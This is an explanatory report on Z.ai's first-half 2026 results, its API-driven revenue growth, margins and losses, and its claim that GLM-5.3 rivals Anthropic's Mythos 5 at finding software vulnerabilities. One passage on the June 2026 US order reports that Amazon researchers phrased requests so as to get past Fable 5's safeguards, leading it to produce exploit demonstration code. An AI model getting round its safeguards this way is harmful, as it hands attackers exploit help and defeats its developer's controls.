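# Z.ai's 400% revenue growth and its claim to rival Anthropic's Mythos (August 2026)

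## The company, its two claims and the model it compared itself with

Z.ai is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing that develops the GLM family of language models. It called itself Zhipu AI until 2025, and many journalists still use that name. On 14 August 2026 it presented a new model, GLM-5.3, and said the model came close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software. Anthropic, an American company, develops Mythos 5 and lets only selected organisations use it. On 31 August Z.ai published its first-half results. Mo and Baptista (2026), in *Zhipu AI first-half revenue grows 400%*, put revenue at 953.9 million yuan, or about $142 million.

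Some journalists combined the two claims. *Creștere de 400% a veniturilor unei companii de AI din China* (Jucan, 2026) covered the results for the Romanian site HotNews under a headline about the 400% growth of a Chinese company that claims a model comparable to Mythos. The revenue figure includes no sales of that model, GLM-5.3, because the half-year ended on 30 June, more than six weeks before Z.ai announced it, but readers could easily conclude from the headline that the model brought in the money. The company may have contributed to the confusion by also discussing GLM-5.3 in its results announcement, which *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

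A 400% increase makes revenue five times what it was. 李 gives the exact figure as 399.7%, which implies revenue of about 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half* describes the same growth as "nearly fivefold" and attributes it to sales of models over the internet.

The revenue claim can be checked against Z.ai's accounts, which the company has to publish because its shares trade in Hong Kong. Anyone can break the revenue down by line of business and compare it with costs. As of 14 August, the only evidence for the comparison with Mythos was Z.ai's own account of its tests. Hardly anyone outside the company could use GLM-5.3 yet, and few people could use Mythos 5.

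### Z.ai and the GLM models

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in 2019 to turn their work on language models into a business. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations. Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled American technology to organisations on the list. The best chips for training and running AI models are American designs, and Mo and Baptista say Z.ai has been using more Chinese ones. The company took its present name later in 2025. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the code 2513, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). The August results were its first half-year figures as a listed company.

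GLM stands for General Language Model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. In the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on general data to produce a base model. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer teaches the base model to carry out tasks. This is now done largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributes the improvement to more post-training.

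Many customers use Z.ai's GLM models by connecting their own software to the company's servers through an application programming interface, or API. Their program sends text to the model, which processes it on Z.ai's machines and returns a reply. Z.ai charges for the text by the token, a short unit that is often a word or part of a word. Other customers pay a monthly subscription for help with programming, or have Z.ai install a model on their own computers.

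The remaining way, which costs nothing beyond the hardware, is to download a model and run it. Z.ai's main models are "open-weight", meaning that it publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a model, and anyone may download, run and change them. GLM-5.2 came with the standard MIT licence, which permits commercial use with almost no conditions. It has 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, so running it takes far more than a home computer. But a company with the machines can run it without Z.ai's permission or servers. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so everyone uses Claude through a service that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners can switch off.

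GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026 after GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, established Z.ai's position before the August claim. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, that combines nine evaluations of economically useful work. The best generally available American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 56 and 55, and the next open-weight models scored 44. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. So by June the company had a low-priced model a few points behind the American leaders at general work. That makes the August claim less surprising but doesn't show that it is true, because the index doesn't test skill at breaking into software.

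A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone breach its security. An exploit is working code that does so. Finding a vulnerability is often much easier than writing an exploit for it, and many known vulnerabilities never get one.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 for cyber tasks, letting it practise them in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company judged the model capable enough to justify withholding its weights for two weeks, giving access only to selected security partners while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it says its GLM models found, over 1,000 of them in the two most serious classes. That total covers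 the whole GLM family, so it doesn't measure GLM-5.3's performance. GLM-5.3's headline scores were strong on finding known vulnerabilities but weaker on writing exploits, where Z.ai's own table placed it behind two American models.

Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on leading American models kept those models from helping.

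### The Mythos models

Mythos became a standard for comparison because of how Anthropic introduced it. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous uses. It therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a programme also called Project Glasswing. The programme had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for them, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per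 million output tokens, roughly 18 and 28 times what Z.ai later charged for GLM-5.2.

Anthropic backed the announcement with examples of vulnerabilities it had found using Mythos Preview. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also linked several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

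Like Z.ai's claims, these are a developer's statements about its own product. They were somewhat easier to check, because the maintainers of all three programs had already repaired the flaws. For many other flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that it could later use to prove it had known the details in April. It also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never done this before for a model it wasn't selling.

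Anthropic attributes these abilities to Mythos's general skill at programming and reasoning, whereas GLM-5.3 was trained specifically for them. Two models could therefore score the same on a test of finding vulnerabilities but differ widely at everything else, so a claim to be close to Mythos at that task is much narrower than a claim to be close to it overall.

It also matters which Mythos model Z.ai compared itself with. By the end of 2026 Anthropic had given the name to four models, and it sells a closely related line, Fable, to the public.

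| Model | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public, with safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | On offer by 6 October 2026 | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's vetting |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's vetting |

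Z.ai chose Mythos 5 for its comparison. *Behold Mythos!* presents Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as updates of Mythos Preview. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 came with automatic filters that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5.

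This arrangement makes comparisons easy to get wrong. If a tester gives Fable 5 cybersecurity tasks with the filters on, Opus 4.8 may answer some of them, and the score will then understate the underlying model's ability. Press reports did not always distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Axios, for example, compared GLM-5.3's results with those of Fable 5, although Z.ai's claim was about Mythos 5.

In October Anthropic replaced the original circle of Mythos partners with a programme of three access tiers, to which security teams can apply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, more than Mythos 5.1. A rival that matched Mythos in the summer could therefore be well behind it by November.

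### The American restriction of June 2026

Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to both models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

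Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the end of the month, is more specific. It reports that researchers at Amazon found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the Amazon method exposed nothing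 that an attacker could not get elsewhere, and the government reacted more to the breach of the safeguards than to any resulting harm.

The government eased the restriction on 26 June, when it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out their access with the government when the controls ended.

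Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after customers around the world had seen an American model shut down. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive, which seems plausible because nobody can withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. It is less clear how much this added to Z.ai's sales, since only 18 days of the reported half-year remained and a customer who downloads the weights and runs them on other machines pays Z.ai nothing.

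### Earlier claims to match Mythos

At least two companies compared themselves with Mythos before Z.ai did. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed to match it, and the Chinese security firm 360 said in June that its AI tools, which it calls Yitian Tulong, could rival it. On 25 June, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos* that it was unclear whether anyone had verified 360's claim or whether customers outside China could get the tools. Mythos 5 was still switched off that day.

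A company that Anthropic hasn't approved to use a Mythos model can't run one, so it has to compare its own results with scores that somebody else has published. Those scores may come from a different set-up, with more time or better tools for one model than for the other. Z.ai had the same problem in August, but it also promised to release the weights of GLM-5.3, which would let outsiders check at least Z.ai's own results.

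## Where the fivefold revenue came from

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange, breaks down the 763 million yuan increase that brought revenue to five times its level a year earlier. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

### Revenue by line of business

Z.ai splits its revenue into four lines. The table gives them in millions of yuan, with each line's share of the total in brackets.

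| Line of business | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform and API | 29.1 (15.2%) | 825.2 (86.5%) | +796.1 |
| Enterprise agents | 13.7 (7.2%) | 55.6 (5.8%) | +41.8 |
| Enterprise general-purpose models | 147.6 (77.3%) | 67.0 (7.0%) | −80.5 |
| Technical services and others | 0.5 (0.3%) | 6.1 (0.7%) | +5.6 |
| Total | 190.9 | 953.9 | +763.0 |

The Information notes that the first line also includes services such as coding, so it is a little broader than its name. The other three lines make up the on-premises business (installations on customers' own computers), where revenue fell 20.5%, from 161.8 million to 128.7 million yuan.

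The API business accounted for all of Z.ai's revenue growth. API revenue rose by 796.1 million yuan, while on-premises revenue fell by 33.1 million, or a fifth, so total revenue grew by 763 million.

API revenue grew by 2,735.7%, to more than 28 times its earlier size. The percentage is so large partly because API revenue was only about $4 million in the first half of 2025. Comparing with the second half of 2025 avoids this low base. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was 724.3 million yuan, according to Yicai Global, and 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, puts the on-premises part at 534 million. Subtracting the first half leaves about 161 million yuan of API revenue and 372 million of on-premises revenue for the second half. From that half-year to the next, API revenue grew about fivefold, on-premises revenue fell by almost two-thirds, and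 total revenue rose by about 79%. The on-premises drop is much larger than the year-on-year figure suggests, but some of it may be due to timing, since project revenue depends on when Z.ai delivers.

Z.ai has given two slightly different explanations for the shrinking on-premises business. In the filing, it says it "proactively scaled back" on-premises software licensing. But in *智谱电话会*, a Wallstreetcn account of the results call, 龙 quotes the board secretary, Xiao Lei, as telling analysts that the company had not planned the change in its revenue mix and that it followed naturally from better models. 魏 (2026), in *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了*, thinks both are partly true. Custom projects need a lot of staff and the customers pay slowly, so Z.ai had good reasons to want fewer of them.

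Z.ai reports that a number of on-premises customers switched to its cloud service, so some of the lost revenue moved to the API line. But even if all of the 80.5 million yuan fall in sales of enterprise general-purpose models had moved there, it would account for only a tenth of the increase in API revenue. The rest had to come from new customers or from customers who spent more.

Enterprise agents, systems that carry out multi-step work inside a company, were the only sizeable part of the on-premises business to grow. Their revenue quadrupled but is still less than 6% of the total.

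Z.ai's half-year revenue was about 29% below the Bloomberg forecast of 1.35 billion yuan cited by 魏. 魏 also cites Bank of America's securities arm, which attributes the shortfall partly to timing. GLM-5.2 came into wide use only from mid-June, so much of its revenue will fall in the second half. 魏 adds that forecasters underestimated the price war among Chinese AI companies and expected on-premises sales to hold up better.

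### Coding agents and the Coding Plan

Z.ai says coding was its main source of revenue in the half-year. Coding uses far more tokens than conversation. A chatbot usually answers a question in one go. A coding agent reads the existing code, looks for the problem, edits files, runs the program and tries again if the result is wrong, according to AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). At each step the agent usually resends the earlier steps along with the new material, so the model can process the same text dozens of times.

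An agent that takes 30 steps and sends 50,000 tokens at each one would use 1.5 million input tokens. At GLM-5.2's list price, that would cost about $2.10 before any discount for repeated text, while a chat question of 1,000 tokens would cost about a seventh of a cent. A developer who gives an agent several such tasks a day can bring Z.ai more revenue than a thousand people asking it occasional questions.

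Besides charging developers by the token, Z.ai sells a programming subscription with a usage allowance, the GLM Coding Plan. It limited sales of the subscription for most of the half-year because it didn't have enough computing power. The company says in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (吕, 2026) that demand rose tenfold after it released GLM-5 in February, and that almost all of its spare computing capacity was gone within the week. According to *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026), Z.ai then rationed the Coding Plan to 500 places a day and fully reopened it only in late July and early August.

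Z.ai also raised the price by 30% or more from 12 February, according to a headline in DoNews' *智谱*, a list of the Chinese site's stories on the company. It dropped its discount for first-time buyers at the same time. One would expect both changes from a company with more customers than it can serve.

According to its accounts, Z.ai recognised 99.6 million yuan of revenue gradually over time and the other 854.3 million at a point in time, such as when it delivered a product or a customer used the service. If it spreads subscription income over the months each subscription covers, as companies normally do, its Coding Plan subscription brought in at most about a tenth of total revenue. The true share is probably lower, because the 99.6 million also includes some on-premises services. Most of the API revenue therefore seems to have come from customers who paid for what they used.

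In the filing, Z.ai reports that use of its Coding Plan subscription rose more than 23-fold between the start of the year and 31 August. Xiao told analysts that use had grown 15-fold in August, after the reopening and a price rise. If the two figures count the same thing, most of the growth came after the half-year had ended.

The shortage also cost Z.ai API revenue. Z.ai told analysts that after it released GLM-5.2 in June, it could handle only about 10% of the demand for the model. Most of the rest went to other companies that had downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves. Publishing the weights may have made the model popular faster than Z.ai could have managed alone, but for a time Z.ai earned little or nothing directly from roughly nine-tenths of the use. It has since signed agreements with several cloud providers to host GLM models and share the income, which it expects to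 start booking in October.

### Why token growth and price growth don't multiply

API revenue rose to 28 times its level a year earlier, and to about five times its level in the previous half-year. Z.ai reports that the number of tokens its cloud platform processes rose more than 40-fold between the beginning of 2026 and 31 August, and that its average API price rose by about 101%. Multiplying those two increases would seem to give an 80-fold rise in revenue, which is larger than either actual increase.

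The figures don't match mainly because they cover different periods. The token figure compares the beginning of the year with the end of August, so it includes two months of fast growth that aren't in the half-year accounts. Half-year revenue is also a sum of six months, so if sales start low and rise steeply, the low early months hold down the total.

Comparing growth over roughly the same period still doesn't give 80-fold growth. *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 36Kr (36氪), cites people familiar with the company who say its monthly revenue rate grew 15-fold between January and July. By August the rate had risen another 60%, to about 24 times its January level. That is less than the growth in tokens alone. If these figures are right, Z.ai's average income per token across the whole platform fell by roughly 40% while its average API price doubled.

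This is possible because the two averages cover different tokens. The token count covers the whole platform, including the Coding Plan, whose subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much of their allowance they use. The price covers only the API. A test in late August may also have distorted the count. Z.ai was testing a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the name Ox-Alpha on two outside platforms, where people ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. The model's price is a tenth of GLM-5.2's, so that traffic, if Z.ai included it, added many tokens but little revenue.

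AIX财经 points out that the average price also moves when customers switch models, so the 101% increase doesn't mean that Z.ai doubled its list prices. For example, a company might charge 1 yuan per unit for its small model and 5 yuan per unit for its large one. If 10% of use is on the large model, the average price is 1.40 yuan. If that share rises to 45%, the average doubles to 2.80 yuan without any change to the price list.

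Z.ai also raised its list prices. 36氪 reports that it increased API prices by about 83% in the first quarter alone, while calls to its models still grew by about 400%. Together with the August figures, this suggests that most of the price rise came early in the year and most of the volume growth came later, though the two sets of figures may not use the same definitions.

Z.ai grew while raising its prices, which is unusual in a market where many competitors cut theirs. It is unclear whether it can keep raising them. According to Yicai Global, chairman Liu Debing said on the results call that the price of any given level of intelligence will keep falling, and that companies can charge more only for models able to do new kinds of work. If he is right, each price rise will last only until competitors match the model that justified it. GLM-5.3-Flash will also lower Z.ai's average price as more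 customers use it.

### How much depends on the largest customers

The cloud platform had more than 7.4 million registered companies and developers on 31 August, 144% more than at the start of the year. Daily active paying users rose 603%, or about sevenfold. Token use rose more than 40-fold, so the average paying user now uses perhaps six times as many tokens as in January, assuming that non-paying users use relatively few.

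Average daily use by the ten customers that bring in the most revenue was up 98 times since the beginning of the year, more than twice the growth of the platform as a whole. Z.ai presents this as a sign that large customers have moved from trying the model out to relying on it. That may be true, but if Z.ai picked the ten by their recent revenue, it selected for customers who had grown a lot, and some of them may barely have used the platform in January.

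The 98-fold figure also measures use, not the share of revenue that the ten customers provide. AIX财经 says customer retention and revenue concentration will decide whether the growth lasts. A handful of very large buyers appear to matter. According to 龙, Z.ai told analysts that four of China's ten biggest internet companies had made GLM their first choice among models worldwide. A customer of that size can bring in a lot of revenue quickly. But it can also run GLM-5.2's weights on its own machines if the bill gets too high, and several Chinese internet companies develop competing models.

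### Annualised revenue

Z.ai's half-year revenue was already out of date when the company published it, so its managers gave more weight to annualised revenue on the results call. Z.ai calculates this figure, which companies usually call annual recurring revenue (ARR), by multiplying one recent month's revenue by twelve. The figures it has given for 2026, and the monthly revenue they imply, are as follows.

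| Date | Annualised revenue | Implied revenue for one month |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | $250 million | $21 million |
| End of June | $530–540 million | $45 million |
| Early July | $1.0 billion | $83 million |
| August | $1.6 billion | $133 million |
| First half of September | $1.8 billion | $150 million |

The July figure first became public through unnamed sources. Cheng's *China's Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth* is the English version of 36Kr's report. Xiao later listed the figure among Z.ai's official disclosures.

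Dividing $1.6 billion by twelve gives about $133 million for August, or about 896 million yuan at the rate of 6.72 yuan to the dollar given in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (Mo and Baptista, 2026). This figure covers only the cloud platform, but it is nearly as much as Z.ai's entire revenue for January to June, which was 954 million yuan, and more than the 825 million yuan that the API line earned in those six months.

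Calling this figure "annual" revenue assumes that each of the next eleven months will be as good as August. That is fairly safe for a company that sells yearly subscriptions, because most of its customers have already signed for the year. *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (贾, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese site Sina, argues that Z.ai's figure should be discounted because the company recognised 89.6% of its first-half revenue at a point in time rather than over time. Its customers mostly pay for tokens as they use them and could use fewer next month.

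The conclusion seems right, although the 89.6% share is weaker evidence than it looks. The share was already 82% in the first half of 2025, when most revenue came from on-premises projects, so a high share alone doesn't show that customers pay by use. It does show that little of the revenue comes from contracts that continue from month to month.

The revenue figure also depends on the period used to calculate it. Z.ai gave a second figure for August, $2.0 billion, by annualising a week's revenue instead of a month's. This is $400 million higher, but both figures can be correct because a growing business earns more in its latest week than in the average week of the month. A difference in periods may also explain why annualised revenue jumped from about $535 million at the end of June to $1.0 billion in early July. Xiao told analysts that revenue grows in pulses, depending on when new computing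 capacity arrives. Still, a near doubling in a couple of weeks is hard to believe unless Z.ai measured the July figure over a shorter period or the June figure included weeks before GLM-5.2 came out.

Xiao described annualised revenue as a management figure for orders, some of which the company books later. No accounting standard governs it, but the first-half accounts allow a rough check. 36氪's growth figure implies annualised revenue of about $67 million in January. If monthly revenue rose in a straight line from there through the March and June figures, the six months would total about $150 million. Z.ai reported API revenue of about $123 million for the period. The annualised figures therefore appear to run about a fifth above reported revenue, unless more of the growth came late in each quarter. Either way, the two are close enough to give some reassurance about the annualised figures.

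Analysts expect revenue of 5 billion yuan for 2026, according to a J.P. Morgan note that Mo and Baptista cite. If Z.ai earned what its July and August figures imply and then stayed at the August level until December, its revenue for the year would be about 6 billion. Reducing the July-to-December part of that estimate by the same fifth or so brings the total to roughly 5 billion. So Z.ai could meet the forecast without growing after August, as long as customers keep spending as they did that month.

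Z.ai expects much more growth. At the end of August, it forecast annualised revenue of $2.4 billion by the end of the year. In mid-September, it raised the forecast to $3.0 billion. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) attributes the increase to new financing, which had eased the company's shortage of computing power. Even if Z.ai reaches $3.0 billion, its revenue for 2026 will be far lower, because the annualised figure will reflect only the pace at the end of the year.

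The September figure of $1.8 billion isn't quite comparable with August's $1.6 billion because, according to 李, it covers all of Z.ai's business, including on-premises work. That work brought in only about $19 million in the first half, so at the same pace it would add about $40 million a year, and the cloud platform would still have grown since August. The September figure could overstate Z.ai's growth by more if it includes new orders for what the company calls Co-work, in which its models carry out professional tasks such as security audits. Z.ai reported more than 1 billion yuan of industry orders for such work in the month after it launched GLM-5.3. 吕 warns that Z.ai has yet to recognise the revenue from these orders.

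### Z.ai and its rivals

In September the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated the annualised revenue of the main Chinese and American AI companies. CNBC reported the estimates, and China Money Network summarised them. The figure for Z.ai comes from the company itself.

| Company | Country | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | United States | $40 billion |
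| ByteDance | China | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | China | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | China | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | China | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | China | $800 million |
| DeepSeek | China | $500 million |

On this measure, the two American companies together earn $105 billion a year, and the six Chinese companies together earn $10.5 billion, a tenth as much. Z.ai earns the most among the Chinese companies that work only on AI, a group that excludes ByteDance and Alibaba, which are much larger and have many other products. Anthropic earns about 36 times as much as Z.ai.

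The American total is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) also estimates $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by August, though the two estimates may rely on some of the same company statements. The Chinese figures are less reliable. According to 钛媒体's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？*, reports of DeepSeek's new funding round put the company's annualised revenue at about $1 billion less than a week after China Money Network published its summary. That is twice Rhodium's estimate. Companies also differ in how they count sales through cloud providers. Some include everything the customer pays and others only their own share, which will matter for Z.ai once its cloud agreements bring in money.

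Z.ai's lead over MiniMax, another Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, depends heavily on the measure. 魏 writes that Z.ai's annualised revenue in August was 2.5 times MiniMax's, but this uses the $2.0 billion figure for Z.ai, which is based on one week's revenue. Using the figure based on a month's revenue, the ratio is two. AIX财经 reports that recognised revenue in the first half was much closer, at about $140 million for Z.ai and $120 million for MiniMax. Z.ai pulled ahead mainly over the summer, and so far only annualised figures show this.

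Xiao preferred to measure Z.ai's distance from Anthropic in time. Z.ai's $1.6 billion in August was about what Anthropic had reached in March 2025, which put Z.ai 17 months behind, down from 24 when it started. 36氪 similarly finds that Z.ai grew from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, while Anthropic took 15. Z.ai had the advantage of selling to developers who by 2026 were already used to paying for coding agents, a market Anthropic had done much to create. A 17-month gap is also large at these growth rates, since by Xiao's dating and Rhodium's estimate, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fortyfold in the year and a half after it reached Z.ai's August level.

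## Costs, losses and the money that covers them

For every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 0.74 yuan on providing its services and 2.23 yuan on research. The table shows the accounts from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* per yuan of revenue. KPMG has reviewed these accounts, which is a lighter check than an audit.

| Per yuan of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
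|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of providing the service | −0.50 | −0.74 |
| Gross profit | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Research and development | −8.35 | −2.23 |
| Selling, marketing and administration | −2.06 | −0.29 |
| Other operating items | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Operating loss | −9.95 | −2.25 |
| Financial items and tax | −2.40 | +0.08 |
| Net loss | −12.35 | −2.17 |

Z.ai's loss was far smaller relative to revenue than a year earlier, mainly because revenue grew fivefold while research spending grew by a third. Spending on selling and administration also fell, from 394 million yuan to 281 million. Only direct costs grew faster than revenue, rising more than sevenfold from 95 million yuan to 702 million. Z.ai attributes this increase to fees for computing services.

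### Why the gross margin fell while the API margin rose

Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 50.0% to 26.4%. Over the same period, the gross margin on its API business rose from −0.4% to 24.6%. The overall margin could fall while the API margin rose because the API business, which has the lower margin, grew from 15.2% of revenue to 86.5%.

On-premises software has a high margin because another copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, and the customer supplies the computers. By contrast, API customers use Z.ai's computing power for every token. In the first half of 2025, on-premises software had a 59.1% margin and brought in nearly all the revenue, so the overall margin was close to that figure.

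The effect of the change in mix can be worked out by changing one thing at a time.

| Step | Overall gross margin |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025, as reported | 50.0% |
| With the 2026 mix of revenue but the 2025 margins | 7.6% |
| With the API margin raised to 24.6% as well | 29.2% |
| With the on-premises margin lowered to 37.9% as well | 26.4% |

If margins in the API and on-premises businesses had stayed the same, the shift towards the API would have cut Z.ai's overall margin by 42 percentage points. A higher API margin restored almost 22 of those points, while a lower on-premises margin cut another three. Gross profit still rose from 95 million to 252 million yuan. The API business contributed 203 million of the 252 million, after a gross loss of about 0.1 million a year earlier.

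The on-premises margin fell partly because Z.ai sold fewer standard models, which are cheap to deliver, and more enterprise agents, which need a lot of work for each customer. The margin on agents dropped from 64.6% to 35.6%. Z.ai expects it to recover as the business grows.

Z.ai attributes its better API margin to spreading fixed costs over more tokens, raising prices and cutting the cost of inference, which is running a finished model for customers. But most of the improvement came before 2026. The API margin was 18.9% for all of 2025 and slightly negative in the first half, so it must have been about 22% in the second half. API revenue grew fivefold from that half to the first half of 2026, while the margin rose by only about two points. If costs per token had also been falling quickly, growth on that scale and higher prices would normally have raised the margin more.

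The overall margin fell in steps. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts it at 41.0% for all of 2025, which implies about 38% for the second half. The decline is nearly over, because the API business's share of revenue can't grow much more. From now on, the overall margin will mostly follow the API margin.

### Research spending and the two measures of loss

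Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, 2.2 times its revenue and more than eight times its gross profit. It attributes the 33.6% increase in this spending to model training. Staff pay could account for less than a quarter of the total, since the company paid all its 981 permanent employees 482 million yuan, including shares.

Z.ai's net loss shrank by 12.1%, from 2.36 billion to 2.07 billion yuan, while its adjusted net loss grew, also by 12.1%, from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. The adjusted figure excludes three items, which account for the difference between the two losses.

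| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| Less share-based pay | 158.9 | 85.8 |
| Less change in the book value of instruments issued to investors | 429.3 | 22.1 |
| Less listing expenses | 17.7 | 0 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |

The second item, a loss on shares that investors could make Z.ai buy back, matters most. Some investors held this right before Z.ai listed, and accounting rules treat such shares as a debt. As the debt grew, Z.ai had to book the increase as a loss, although it paid nobody. The right ended with the listing on 8 January 2026, so the loss for 2026 covers only about a week. The listing also turned a liability of 10.1 billion yuan into ordinary share capital without Z.ai repaying any of it.

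This item alone reduced the net loss by 407 million yuan. The net loss narrowed by only 286 million, so it would have grown without this item. A headline about a narrower loss is therefore correct, but readers can learn almost nothing about the business from it. The net loss measures the total change that the accounting rules attribute to the half-year, including the effects of old agreements with investors. The adjusted loss is a better measure of whether the business is getting closer to paying for itself, and by that measure it moved further away.

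Z.ai's adjusted loss excludes paper losses but includes some gains that also have little to do with selling models. Its share of the profits of associates, companies in which it owns a minority stake, rose from 14 million to 144 million yuan, and gains in the value of its financial investments rose from 10 million to 50 million. Without these two items, the adjusted loss would have grown by about 22%, from 1.78 billion to 2.16 billion yuan. The operating loss, which excludes both items but includes share-based pay, grew by 13% to 2.15 billion.

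According to AIX财经, gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan and research spending by about 540 million, so the extra gross profit covered less than 30% of the extra research. But the adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 to 2.1 yuan. Z.ai emphasises ratios of this kind in its filing and says it values them more than scale. They are bound to improve when revenue grows fivefold from a small base, though, and the company still needs cash to pay its suppliers.

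AIX财经 puts the half-year adjusted losses of Z.ai and MiniMax at around $290 million each. It reports slightly higher revenue at Z.ai and a gross margin of 17.9% at MiniMax. MiniMax also sells consumer products and earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, so the comparison is better evidence of how expensive the industry is than of which company has the better business.

### Where the computing comes from

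Board secretary Xiao Lei said on the results call that Z.ai uses its own computers, rents others and buys computing as a service, 吕 reports. It uses them for every stage of training and for serving customers. The accounts suggest that it bought little hardware of its own in the half-year. Capital expenditure was 391 million yuan, but 360 million of that came from buying one company, Beijing Hongzuan, for its property and equipment, which left 31 million, too little to buy many AI chips.

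Z.ai's prepayments, mostly for computing services, rose from 116 million to 1.24 billion yuan in six months. Over the same period, the amount it owed for computing it had already used almost doubled to 1.43 billion yuan. Paying so much in advance makes sense because Z.ai has had to turn customers away for lack of capacity. In June it also agreed to pay 292 million yuan for 60% of XCore Sigma, which develops AI infrastructure.

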